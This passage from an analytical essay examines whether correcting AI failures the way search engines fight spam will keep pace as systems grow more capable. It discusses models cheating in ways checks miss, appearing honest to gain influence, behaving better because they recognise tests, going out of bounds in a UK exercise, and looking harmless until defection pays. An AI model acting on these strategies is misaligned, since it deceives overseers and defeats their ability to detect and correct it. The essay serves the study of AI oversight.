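A penalty may teach a model to stop cheating or to cheat in ways the check can't detect. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 versions of a model, of which 890 don't cheat, 100 cheat in ways the check detects, and 10 cheat in ways it misses. The check works well if the developer uses it to discard the 100, because the share of cheaters falls from 11 percent to 1.1 percent.

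But suppose the developer then keeps the 20 highest-scoring versions. If hidden cheating raises the score enough, all 10 remaining cheating versions will be among them and make up half of those chosen. A second check that catches nine of those 10 before the final choice would reduce the share to one in 20. But it has to look for different signs from the first, and it will become less useful if the developer also trains models to pass it.

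The same selection happens in search, because the spam that survives is the spam that detectors miss. The first premise does not account for this. Even if a developer promptly corrects each known fault, the corrections can make the remaining faults harder to find.

Christiano expects a severe version of the problem with systems that seek influence. If people give more power to systems that appear honest, appearing honest becomes the best way for such a system to gain power. A milder version can matter even if current systems don't seek influence. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and the UK institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The cause could be improved training, which would mean the correction removed a fault. It could also be the models' awareness that they were being tested, in which case the correction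 may have made the fault harder to observe.

### Judging work that the judge can't do

A rater at Google can easily check whether a page gives a pharmacy's opening hours. Christiano's examples of hard-to-measure goals are more difficult to check. It's much easier to count how many people an AI system has persuaded than to tell whether it has helped them work out what is true.

How much this matters depends on the task. Software can check a mathematical proof written in a suitable form even if no person could have found the proof, so a very capable system doesn't necessarily need a very capable judge. But no such software can establish that a business plan is honest or that a new policy will help the public.

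Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They had leading agents write research papers, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This is partly reassuring, because the experts could still recognize poor work. The situation is harder when a system's mistakes are too subtle for any available expert to detect.

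Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this gap will become very wide, because people will have AI tools of their own. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests. Grace similarly argues that AI should be compared with people who have the best available tools. Christiano anticipated part of this answer and warned that if the tools that check an AI system come from similar training, they may develop the same tendency to seek influence. People would then need some way to judge the tools.

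### Many attackers or many copies

Search engines deal with large numbers of spammers who mostly act separately. Suppose 1,000 unrelated programs each have a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. About 10 will fail on a typical day, and there will almost never be more than 30 failures in a day. If instead 1,000 copies of one model share a fault that some outside event triggers on 1 percent of days, the average is still 10 failures a day, but all 1,000 will fail together on three or four days a year.

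A long record of manageable failures in the first situation is therefore weak evidence about the second. This weakens the third premise, because developers may need to prevent a kind of failure that search engineers seldom faced. In Christiano's worst case, for example, one shock causes some automated systems to fail, and their failures set off others.

Copies also make correction easier. Removing one spammer leaves the others active, while repairing a model can protect everyone who uses the updated version. Copies don't always behave identically. In the UK exercise, about one run in five went out of bounds, so early failures could have warned the testers about later runs. Such a warning helps only if it leaves enough time to act before the other failures.

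### Current systems and more capable ones

The third premise is mostly sound for current systems. Developers and testers have found many failures, traced some of their causes and produced models that behave better in tests. Even the break-ins of 2026 left records that investigators could study.

The premise is much less secure for systems that understand their situation better than their overseers do. Several of the developer's advantages could shrink at once, because such a system might recognize tests, exploit gaps in the limits placed on it and produce work that nobody can judge. Google has dealt with clever spammers, but never with one more capable than all its engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with much more advanced AI than today's, but they write that they don't know what comes after it.

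People also disagree about what the recent incidents imply for more capable systems. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, argue that the models broke rules because they couldn't step back and question a plan that had stopped making sense, as a truly general intelligence would. If so, today's incidents are a poor guide to how such a system would behave, and perhaps too pessimistic. Christiano's account suggests that a more capable system might also cause fewer incidents at first, but because it had learned to look harmless until it could gain more by acting otherwise. He adds that if developers are good at stopping small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one as a warning. A fall in visible failures would therefore fit both accounts.
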